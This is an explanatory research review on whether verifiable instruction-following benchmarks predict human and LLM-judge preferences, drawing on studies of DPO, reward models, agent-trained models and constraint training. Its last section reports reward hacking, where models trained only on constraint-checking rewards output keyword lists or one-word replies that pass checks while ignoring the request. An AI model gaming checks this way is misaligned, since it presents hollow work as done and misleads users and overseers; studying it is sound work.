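Someone who only wants to pick a model may not care why constraint scores predict votes. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability across a school, so a visitor guessing which of two pupils reads better would benefit from comparing their shoe sizes.

The same goes for choosing among very different models. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.90 means the scores correctly order about 86% of randomly chosen pairs of models. A small team comparing a dozen open models of different sizes and ages could reasonably use IFEval to narrow the list. But an average of ordinary capability tests might work equally well, and a team that already has one may learn little from adding a constraint score. In the invented example, where the partial correlation is 0.26, the constraint score would correctly order only about 58% of pairs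 of equally capable models.

The prediction also relies on constraint scores continuing to rise and fall with capability, which they may not do if only some developers train heavily on constraints.

A developer therefore can't use the correlation to judge whether a training change was worthwhile. Suppose a developer trains an existing model on verifiable constraints and its score rises from 70% to 85%. Among released models, a model that scores 15 points higher usually also has better knowledge and reasoning, which may be why voters prefer it, but the developer's training may not have improved either.

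Even the partial correlation wouldn't show whether constraint training raises a model's share of votes, lowers it or has no effect. It compares existing models of similar capability, and the differences between them can have other causes. For example, a developer that takes care over constraints may also take care over tone, and voters may be responding to the tone. To measure the effect of constraint training, the developer would have to collect votes comparing the model's answers from before and after the training.

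## Does the agreement hold among models trained from the same base?

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often continues with preference optimization. Capability varies much less among assistants post-trained from the same base than among a collection of released models, so it is less likely to explain any agreement between the assistants' constraint scores and preference ratings.

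Among assistants trained from the same base model, studies find that verifiable instruction-following scores correlate weakly or not at all with user preference and broader alignment, and in a few cases the correlation is negative. But most of these studies compared only a handful of models with similar instruction-following scores, so they can't estimate the correlation precisely.

### DPO pleased the judge without improving compliance

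Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on three public datasets. They measured each version before and after DPO on the same preference data. Their instruction-following score combines IFEval with 200 prompts from another benchmark, LiveBench. They measured preference with Arena-Hard, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

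| Fine-tuning data | Instruction following, before → after DPO | Change | Arena-Hard, before → after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 43.8 → 44.5 | +0.7 | 4.3 → 12.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | 36.6 → 38.5 | +1.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | 41.4 → 39.4 | −2.0 | 9.2 → 13.8 | +4.6 |

The instruction-following scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so none of the three changes after DPO is distinguishable from zero. The Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases, and the Magpie model's more than doubled.

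The three datasets also rank in opposite orders on the two measures, both before and after DPO. The Tülu models followed instructions best and did worst with the judge, and the Magpie models did the reverse. The instruction-following gap between Tülu and Magpie, 7 points before DPO and 6 after, is larger than the combined margin of error, so at least in this pair, the judge scored the model that really was better at following instructions lower.

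Feuer and colleagues also applied five preference-optimization methods to the UltraChat model. ORPO had the highest instruction-following score (42.9) and scored 11.5 on Arena-Hard, while IPO had the lowest instruction-following score (38.6) and scored 15.7 on Arena-Hard. The rank correlation between the two scores across all five methods works out to −0.9, but with only five models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The instruction-following scores also span only 4.3 points, not much more than the margin of error.

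### What the judges rewarded

To find out what influenced the judges' choices, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge compared answers on five separate qualities before giving an overall verdict. They used four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and correlated the models' scores on each quality with their overall scores.

| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
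|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Style here meant varied vocabulary, some creativity and a friendly tone. The instructions counted compliance, including with format requests, as part of correctness. Verifiable constraints therefore fall under correctness, which tracked the verdict fairly well, though less closely than style did.

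These correlations don't show how much weight the judges gave each quality. A judge that favors an answer may score it higher on every quality, and in a separate analysis of one judge's scores, style, completeness and correctness mostly rose and fell together. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers altered the top-scoring model's answers, one feature at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

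| Change to the answers | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because sarcasm affects every sentence and a reversed fact affects only one. Still, a judge that scores mainly on substance shouldn't penalize brevity nearly five times as heavily as a serious error. The penalty for short answers also suggests how DPO could raise a judge's score without changing compliance. DPO can make answers longer and warmer, and word-count and keyword checks won't detect that change unless the prompt requires it.

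These results all come from small models and judges from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges may be less easily swayed by superficial appeal, and a judge's preferences are not the same as a user's.

### Choosing different training data

Another way to get many assistants from one base is to vary the fine-tuning data. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, did this with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 model. They compared random selection with popular methods for picking the best examples, such as taking those with the longest responses or those GPT-3.5 rated highest. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples at a time from four instruction datasets, which made more than 60 combinations.

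With 1,000 examples, IFEval accuracy and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were only very weakly related. With the largest selections, models with higher IFEval accuracy tended to have lower win rates. Diddee and Ippolito showed this in a chart but gave no correlation coefficient. They worried that a developer who chose a selection method using one benchmark could regret it after running the other.

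The study's main finding was that no selection method consistently beat random selection, so many of the models may have been about equally good. That would partly explain why the two benchmarks ranked them differently, since there would be little difference in quality to measure. The win rates were also noisy, because the researchers saved money by running only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Small differences and noise explain a correlation near zero better than a negative one.

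Later work on newer base models has also found that training data can improve one skill without improving others. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of a dataset, selected by different methods. One method gave a win rate of 7.6% on AlpacaEval and a score of 35.5 on a set of reasoning puzzles, while another gave 5.3% and 40.9. They didn't report IFEval scores, so their results are only indirect evidence about constraint scores.

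*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports IFEval scores for eight ways of training one base model. The scores ranged from 52.3% to 57.3%, while a win rate on 129 other prompts ranged from 32.6% to 90.7%. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.4. This is weak evidence, because the win rate is based on the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to answers, not on answers they wrote. The labels for the better answers also came from the same family of evaluators that had chosen the training data. As with DPO, though, a measure of preference changed a lot while compliance barely changed.

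### Ten models and human voters

These studies all used automatic judges, so RSI Arena, an October 2026 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people voted, is more useful. Each of its ten AI agents ran on a different frontier model and had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to post-train the same NVIDIA base model. Their task was to build the strongest model they could, with no benchmark named. All ten fine-tuned the base model on public instruction data, and six then used preference optimization.

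Over four days, visitors at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online compared the models' answers without knowing which model was which. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read both answers and excluded conversations with web search from the ratings, which left 795 votes. The comparison also included NVIDIA's own assistant, post-trained from the same base, as a reference.

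| Model, by the agent that trained it | IFBench score | Rating | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.7% | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.3% | 1,064 | 1,024 |
| Step 5 Preview | 26.0% | 936 | 934 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 25.0% | 983 | 1,002 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24.3% | 1,043 | 1,038 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.3% | 796 | 887 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 23.3% | 992 | 1,025 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.7% | 962 | 982 |
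| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.7% | 967 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21.3% | 913 | 938 |
| *NVIDIA's own version* | *33.3%* | *1,182* | *1,094* |

The IFBench scores are far below those of leading released models, partly because most versions, including NVIDIA's, answered without reasoning at length first. With reasoning switched on, NVIDIA's version scored 74.7%.

Huang and colleagues published correlations between several benchmarks and the ratings. The figures marked † below are new calculations from their tables and cover the ten agents' models.

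| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with ratings | ρ with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | real users' requests, scored by an LLM judge | 0.95 | 0.88† |
| Arena-Hard | difficult requests, scored by an LLM judge | 0.85 | 0.69† |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.77 | 0.71† |
| IFBench | verifiable constraints | 0.57† | 0.38† |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 0.10 | 0.15† |
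| MultiChallenge | long conversations, scored by an LLM judge | 0.08† | 0.08† |

IFBench's correlation with the votes is 0.57, but with ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, which includes both no relationship and the strong one among released models. WildBench correlated more strongly with the votes than IFBench did, by more than chance would easily explain. A science exam with no chat in it also correlated more strongly than IFBench.

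One reason for the uncertainty is that the ten models scored close together on IFBench. The best passed 83 of the 300 prompts and the worst passed 64. For a score near 24%, the choice of prompts gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation across the ten models was only 2.2. Using the same prompts for every model removes some of that noise, but chance could still account for much of their order. The human ratings were more reliable. With style control, they spanned 208 points, and their margins of error were typically about 50 points either way.

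Adding NVIDIA's version, which had by far the highest IFBench score, raises the correlations to 0.68 and 0.53. A single model can make that much difference when the rest have similar scores.

### Short answers and a preference for length

Most of the disagreement comes from two models, the ones trained by Step 5 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ranked third and joint fifth on IFBench but eighth and last among voters. Both often gave very short answers, with more than a fifth of their replies under 150 characters. Without these two models, IFBench's correlation with the ratings rises to 0.92, or to 0.80 with style control.

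Dropping the worst-fitting points will improve almost any correlation, so those figures only suggest a hypothesis to test on other models. The hypothesis is plausible because a curt reply can satisfy a constraint as well as a full one, and IFBench gives no credit for the fuller answer, but people usually preferred the longer one. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was at least about seven times as long as the other.

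Lists and bold text had larger weights than length in the style adjustment, though these estimates are rough because they all come from the same few hundred votes. By contrast, length dominated in the weights Arena published in 2024.

Length can't fully explain why IFBench correlates weakly with user preference. The correlation fell with style control, but it should have risen if a bias towards long answers had been hiding a strong link between preference and compliance.

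The model from Step 5 Preview ranked third of the ten at meeting IFBench's constraints, but on GPQA Diamond it left out the required final line giving its chosen letter in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. A short program can check for that line as easily as for a keyword, so success on one set of verifiable constraints doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Training on users' votes

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the conversations and votes involving its own model, allowed three more days to improve that model, and collected a new set of votes. This comes closer to testing whether a training change that raises one measure also raises the other, which is what a developer wants to know.

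Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings, with a median gain of 28 points. Benchmark results changed little, and models with larger benchmark gains did not gain more with voters (ρ = −0.19, or −0.17 for IFBench alone).

| Model, by the agent that trained it | Change in IFBench score | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA's version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +1.7 | +172 |
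| Step 5 Preview | −0.3 | +98 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −8.7 | +68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +3.6 | +6 |
| Grok 4.7 | +4.4 | +10 |

After the extra training, the median length of answers from the DeepSeek agent's model rose from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write more. But length doesn't explain every gain, since Step 5 Preview's model improved by 98 points with answers as long as before. GPT-6 Astra's model kept its place while writing much less.

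The MiniMax agent's model is the clearest case of the two measures disagreeing. Its IFBench score fell by a third and it began omitting required answer lines on other tests, but voters came to like it more. Few people would have asked for the formats it was getting wrong in conversation.

However, a correlation of −0.17 isn't evidence that better compliance fails to please users. Apart from the MiniMax agent's model, no model's IFBench score changed by more than 4.4 points, and changes that small are hard to distinguish from noise. The agents also had extra time and computing power along with the votes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. A proper test would need several models whose constraint scores had risen substantially.

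The new ratings correlated with the new IFBench scores at 0.54, or 0.49 with style control, much as before. The outlier this time was the MiniMax agent's model, and without it the style-controlled correlation would be 0.90. In both rounds, most of the models ranked in roughly the same order on IFBench and with voters, but one or two with unusual behavior lowered the correlation. Ten models are too few to show whether those are exceptions or the normal result of post-training.

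### How the agreement can be strong in one group and weak in another

None of this contradicts the correlation of about 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found among 23 released models. A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a model's rating is its capability plus an unrelated effect of style, and that its constraint score is the same capability plus some unrelated noise. Voters in this model don't care about constraints at all. If style and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between rating and constraint score depends only on how much the models differ in capability:

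$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of capability.

| Spread of capability (*s*) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 3, very different models | 0.90 |
| 1, similar models | 0.50 |
| 0.5, nearly equal models | 0.20 |

Voters and benchmark behave the same way in every row. Only the choice of models changes.

Post-training can also widen the differences in style. The ten models in RSI Arena had median answer lengths from 61 to 523 tokens. That range is probably far wider than among finished products from large companies, most of which have had extensive preference training. If the standard deviation of style is 2 instead of 1, the correlation for similar models falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

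But range restriction would also lower the correlation if voters did care about constraints. A partial correlation can help separate the two cases, and Huang and colleagues published enough data to calculate one for their ten models. Their overall measure of capability, the median progress on 12 benchmarks, correlates at 0.73 with the ratings and 0.47 with IFBench. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between IFBench and the ratings is 0.38, or 0.07 with style control. Both could easily be due to chance, and the adjustment may remove slightly too much because IFBench is one of the 12 benchmarks. They are still the right kind of estimate because all three measures come from the same models.

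A narrow range can't explain the reversed order of the Tülu and Magpie models, because it pushes a correlation towards zero, not below it. For the order to reverse, something in the training has to improve style while neglecting or harming compliance. Feuer and colleagues describe the Magpie model after DPO as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, which suggests that its training was very effective at improving style.

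So a developer comparing versions of its own model shouldn't expect people to like the version with the best constraint score most. In RSI Arena, WildBench, which uses an LLM judge, predicted preference better. It correlated with the style-controlled ratings at 0.88 in the first round and still at 0.79 after the agents had trained on votes, so the agreement wasn't only due to a shared preference for long answers.

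## Do people and reward models prefer the answer that meets the constraints?

In 2024, reward models and LLM judges picked the answer that met the constraints only slightly more often than chance. The best judges have improved a lot since then, but most reward models have not. Few studies have directly tested whether ordinary users prefer the compliant answer, so this is still largely unknown.

The studies of judges below mostly compare answers that one model gave to the same prompt, so differences between models can't explain a judge's choice.

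### Judges in 2024 barely beat chance

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark meant to show which reward models will train assistants that people like. For its instruction-following part, four models each answered IFEval prompts 32 times, and IFEval's programs marked every answer as passing or failing. The researchers dropped prompts on which nearly all the answers passed or nearly all failed. They then drew 2,560 pairs of one passing and one failing answer from the remaining prompts.

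Reward models and LLM judges chose the passing answer in 54% to 64% of IFEval pairs. A coin toss would get 50%, and a rule that always picks the longer answer got 52%. They did better on mathematics problems, choosing the right answer over a wrong one in 63% to 86% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose the right answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs but the passing answer in only 58% of the IFEval pairs.

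A simple model shows how little compliance influenced these choices. Suppose that the violation settles the choice in a share *d* of cases and the judge otherwise picks at random among *k* answers. Its accuracy *a* is then

$$a = d + \frac{1-d}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With two answers, 64% accuracy means that the violation settled 28% of choices, and 54% means 8%. Claude's 86% in mathematics gives 72%.

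It is more likely that the judges often failed to notice violations than that they noticed them and preferred those answers anyway for their other qualities. Frick and colleagues began every IFEval prompt with a warning that following all instructions exactly was extremely important, which gave the judges less reason to prefer an answer they knew had broken one.

### Skill with constraints did not predict votes

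Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's results on such pairs predict how much people like the assistants it helps to train. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the answers, and the researchers used each model's scores to choose the better and worse examples for a separate DPO run. The nine resulting assistants then competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

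| Reward model | Chose the compliant answer (IFEval) | Chose the right answer (mathematics) | Agreed with earlier Arena votes | Arena score of the assistant it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 62% | 79% | 67% | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 57% | 71% | 65% | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 64% | 73% | 62% | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 62% | 68% | 59% | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 58% | 71% | 61% | 1,189 |
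| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 70% | 62% | 1,176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 54% | 63% | 57% | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 62% | 70% | 61% | 1,173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 63% | 65% | 59% | 1,172 |
| *ρ with Arena score* | *0.01* | *0.81* | *0.67* | |

The correlations in the last row are new calculations from the paper's figures. Correlating the scores instead of their ranks gives 0.16 for IFEval, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.71 for agreement with votes. Frick and colleagues also found that mathematics was the most predictive of the five checkable benchmarks they tried.

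Nemotron was second best at picking compliant answers, but voters ranked its assistant last. Athene 8B was second worst at picking them, yet voters ranked its assistant second. Choosing a reward model by its IFEval accuracy would not have improved an assistant's ranking with voters in this experiment.

With only nine models, though, chance could have strongly affected these results. The 95% interval around IFEval's correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.66 to 0.67. The IFEval results also span only ten points, and the four lowest Arena scores are nearly tied. The training prompts may also have favored mathematics, since they included 500 mathematics problems and none from IFEval.

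The votes that Frick and colleagues had collected earlier include 4,583 on prompts that Arena had labelled as instruction following. The nine reward models agreed with 56% to 67% of these votes, almost exactly as often as for all prompts. If verifiable constraints often decided these votes, reward models that are poor at spotting violations should have agreed with them less often. The similar agreement is only weak evidence that voters overlook constraints, because many of these prompts probably contain instructions that no program can check.

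### The best judges have improved

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder test that uses constraints from IFBench's collection, such as answering without the letter u. It has 160 real user requests, each with one answer that meets the added constraint and three that don't, so choosing at random scores 25%. The researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the answer worse in other ways, so a loss of quality can't explain a judge's wrong choice.

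In mid-2025 the best reward model, Skywork V2, chose the compliant answer 66% of the time. Its predecessor of the same size, one of Frick and colleagues' nine, chose it 43% of the time. Skywork V2 was still weakest on precise constraints. It scored 97% on the safety part of the benchmark and 98% on a part that tests whether answers stay on topic.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran newer judges on the same 160 requests. The last column shows the result of the formula above with four answers.

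| Judge | Chose the compliant answer | Share of choices settled by compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57% |
| Skywork V2 8B, reward model | 64% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 17% |
| InternLM2 20B, reward model | 34% | 13% |

So the 2024 results no longer apply to the strongest judges, but they still apply to many cheaper ones, including reward models that developers have used for training. This is one reason to combine a reward model with checking programs instead of relying on it alone.

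Picking out compliant answers also seems to be a partly separate skill. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. The models' IFEval scores were less closely related to their scores on the other benchmarks than those scores usually were to each other. That fits the Arena experiment, in which mathematics predicted votes but IFEval didn't.

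### Ranking answers with several constraints

Real requests often contain several constraints, and an answer may meet some but not others. Wen and colleagues built a benchmark for this case, using 842 instructions with about five constraints each. One model wrote eight answers to every instruction. Trained annotators, or programs where available, then checked which constraints each answer met.

One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Reviewers removed pairs in which the less compliant answer was better written or very different in style. Compliance was the main difference in the 71% of pairs they kept.

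The benchmark compares each judge's ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Judge | τ with a checklist of constraints | τ without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.61 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
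| Skywork V2 8B, best reward model | – | 0.13 |

Excluding ties, people rank about 88% of pairs correctly, Gemini 3 Pro about 80% and the best reward model about 57%. Reward models give only one overall score, so they can't use a checklist.

Every judge in the table that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without the checklist did better with it, and the weaker judges improved most. This suggests that judges often miss constraints rather than treat them as unimportant. The comparison is imperfect because judges with the checklist marked one answer at a time, while those without it compared two. Extended reasoning also helped. When the researchers turned it off for GLM-4.6, its τ when using the checklist fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

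Skywork V2 may have done poorly on Wen and colleagues' benchmark, despite scoring 64% on the other test, because the benchmark covers much more than verifiable constraints. It includes long conversations and matters of judgment, such as whether the style suits the situation. Judges did worst on those constraints and better on numbers and formats.

In some conversations, a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) conflicted with the user's request, and the correct answer obeyed the developer. Of the 16 judges tested on these cases, only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini did better than chance. The others tended to choose the answer that gave the user what they had asked for. Users voting in the Arena might well do the same, so whether judges and voters prefer the answer that follows instructions depends on whether the developer or the user gave them.

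### Few studies have asked people

People can judge compliance fairly consistently when that is their task. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts assessed whether 250 answers met constraints on meaning and on business or legal requirements, which are harder to check than a word limit. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, while GPT-4o mini's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83.

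Even so, people miss things when they check constraints. Wen and colleagues had a fresh group of annotators repeat the checking with a checklist. The group scored 0.92 at identifying met constraints but 0.74 at identifying violations, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Violations were rarer, which tends to lower that score. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower, at 0.91 and 0.68.

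None of this shows what people prefer, because the annotators were told to look for violations. Arena visitors get no such instruction, though they know why they asked for, say, 50 words. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that these visitors choose whether to vote, so their votes may not represent everyone who saw a violation.

The closest study of people's preferences is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including any failure to meet the prompt's formatting or length requirements. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating.

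Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they are arguably worse than many faults that readers notice immediately. Annotators agreed closely about refusals (0.94) and less about factual errors (0.64), which take effort to check. They also missed more factual errors when the text sounded confident, but a confident tone did not significantly change how many formatting errors they reported.

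This supports the idea that ratings depend on how visible a fault is. It doesn't show whether people give lower ratings for a missed word limit, because the study put formatting and length in one category. The texts were mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from models that are now obsolete.

Other studies come close to testing whether people prefer the answer that meets the constraints, but they had different aims. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three linguists rated 200 answers separately for compliance, helpfulness and overall quality, but the aim was to compare ways of producing answers. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people explained why an Arena answer had won someone else's vote. The study's 21 categories of reason covered more than 90% of cases,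 but the people explaining the votes could only guess whether a broken constraint had decided them.

### Missed or forgiven?

A voter who picks the non-compliant answer may not have noticed the violation. Few voters will count words to check a 400-word threshold, and an answer of 380 words looks much like one of 410. Violations of many IFBench constraints are also hard to notice. For example, a reader would have to go through the answer word by word to check that no two consecutive words start with the same letter.

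Other violations are easy to notice. A person who asks for Hindi and gets English will notice at once, as will someone who asks for a table and gets an essay. A missing title, or an answer in lower case when the user asked for capitals, is nearly as obvious. Banned commas fall in between, because a reader who remembers the ban can find one quickly but may not think to look.

LLM judges don't necessarily have difficulty with the same things as people. Counting is tedious for people, but a model that reasons at length can do it, though it can still miscount without help from a program. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints* found that LLM judges agreed poorly with people on length limits (κ below 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while scripts agreed with people perfectly.

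A voter may also see the violation and not mind. If the limit was 400 words and the better answer has 405, most people would probably still choose it. IFEval's programs fail a 405-word answer just as they fail a 900-word one. Annotators for *MCJudgeBench* (2026) could mark a constraint as partly met, which is closer to how a user might see it. But someone filling in a form that cuts off text after 400 words has good reason to reject the 405-word answer.

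People may be more forgiving of errors than models are. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) found that people were less sensitive to errors than LLM judges that were advanced at the time, which put more weight on correctness. Those judges are now old, and the study looked at errors in general rather than broken constraints.

Researchers could test both explanations with votes that Arena has already published. They would select prompts with a verifiable constraint, run a program on both answers, and add one term to the formula for style control:

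$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma^{\top} z + \beta\,(c_A - c_B)\right)$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and β measures how much voters favor compliant answers after accounting for model strength and style. If β were 0.4, the compliant answer would win about 60% of contests that were otherwise even. If β were large for obvious constraints such as language but near zero for word counts, voters would probably be missing the word-count violations. If β were small for both, voters would probably be forgiving violations.

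## Can training on checkable constraints make answers less helpful?

Yes, it can. When the whole reward comes from programs that check constraints, a model learns to meet more constraints, but LLM judges rate its answers lower. Developers can prevent most of this drop in quality by also rewarding answer quality, though the constraint score then tends to rise much less.

Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, ran the central experiment. They started with Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had already been trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They added constraints to requests from Tülu's fine-tuning data and rewarded the model for each constraint its answers met.

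| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 |
| IFBench | unfamiliar constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 |
| AlpacaEval | general requests, scored by an LLM judge | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 68.9 | +0.2 |

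The model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate but kept nearly all of its knowledge and mathematical skill, so the training seems to have changed how it answers much more than what it can do.

The results also include a model built on Qwen2.5 7B that scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K. The AlpacaEval score isn't a fair measure of how much helpfulness the training removed, because Pyatkin and colleagues started from a base model, which had never learned to act as an assistant and so had little chat ability to lose. A fair test would use Qwen's finished assistant, whose IFEval score rose from 74.7 to 89.1 with the same kind of training, but they gave no AlpacaEval score for it.

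A smaller amount of constraint training may do no harm. Tülu 3's developers included checkable constraints in a final round of reinforcement learning. This raised the model's IFEval score only slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 33.5 to 34.5. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, say the developers used early stopping as a safeguard, ending the training when general abilities began to decline.

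### How a model learns to answer with a list of keywords

In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and it sells 25 more for every 1-yuan price cut. The model must find the cut that gives the highest profit. Its answer must also have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six passages.

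The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, which gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The overtrained model repeated the required keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

This happens because the reward depends only on what the programs check. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in their usual setup). Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a full solution and a list of keywords both meet every constraint, they receive the same reward, but if the full solution is 50 words too short, the list receives a higher one.

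For many constraints, the easiest shortcut is to write very little. Suppose a rule applies to every word, and each word independently has a 1% chance of breaking it. A 20-word answer then passes 82% of the time, and a 200-word answer only 13% of the time. A model can therefore raise its reward a great deal by cutting content, without getting any better at following the rule.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, saw answers become less helpful in a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. Its average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152 after training on constraint checks alone. When a prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model listed the four names and defined none of them. When another asked what a piece of code does, in an answer that repeats no word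 more than five times, the model replied only "config".

Both replies passed. In the second case, the original model had also passed, with a clear three-sentence explanation, so the training made the answer useless without improving the score on that prompt.

### Is the loss just the price of compliance?

A constraint can make a good answer harder to write. A user who asks for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet should expect a worse summary than they would get without that constraint.

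Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, showing it the prompts without their constraints. The original model's answers scored higher than the trained model's on both benchmarks. This test can't settle whether the training made answers less helpful, because a judge that isn't shown a constraint may penalize an answer for obeying it. For example, an answer with every word on its own line looks like a mistake if the prompt doesn't include the request for that format.

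The 12-point drop in the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate is harder to explain away, because the prompts are mostly everyday requests with few unusual constraints to obey.

Yoon and colleagues provide even better evidence. They repeated the checks-only training on Tülu 3 8B and on two sizes of Qwen3, training each Qwen3 size with and without extended reasoning. Across the five setups, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every setup. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, again saw only the request.

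They then compared the answers prompt by prompt. Quality dropped by 2.05 points where the original model had failed the check and the trained model passed it, and some of that drop could have come from meeting the constraint. But quality also dropped by 1.26 points where both models had passed, even though the original model had already met those constraints with better answers.

Training reduced quality most for constraints on individual words, such as which letters they may start with. The original models had the most trouble with these constraints, and training improved compliance with them the most. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a very short answer has a bigger advantage when a full answer rarely passes.

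### Signs of the same problem in released models

Yoon and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, a newer family of open models from the Allen Institute. They compared three models after DPO with the same models after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers to the underlying requests. Constraints were only one part of that reinforcement learning, so other tasks may also have contributed to the worse answers.

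Yoon and colleagues found that current frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers to the same prompts, according to three LLM judges. All the models did well when given the request without the constraint. Adding the constraint lowered the quality of every model's answers, usually most for the models with the best constraint scores.

In one extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00. A full explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have passed.

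These comparisons are between finished products, so they can't show that constraint training caused the difference. The judges also didn't see the constraints, which puts the models that follow constraints most closely at a disadvantage. Still, the pattern could help explain why several models near the top of IFBench rank well below the leading Claude models in human votes.

### Adding a reward for answering well

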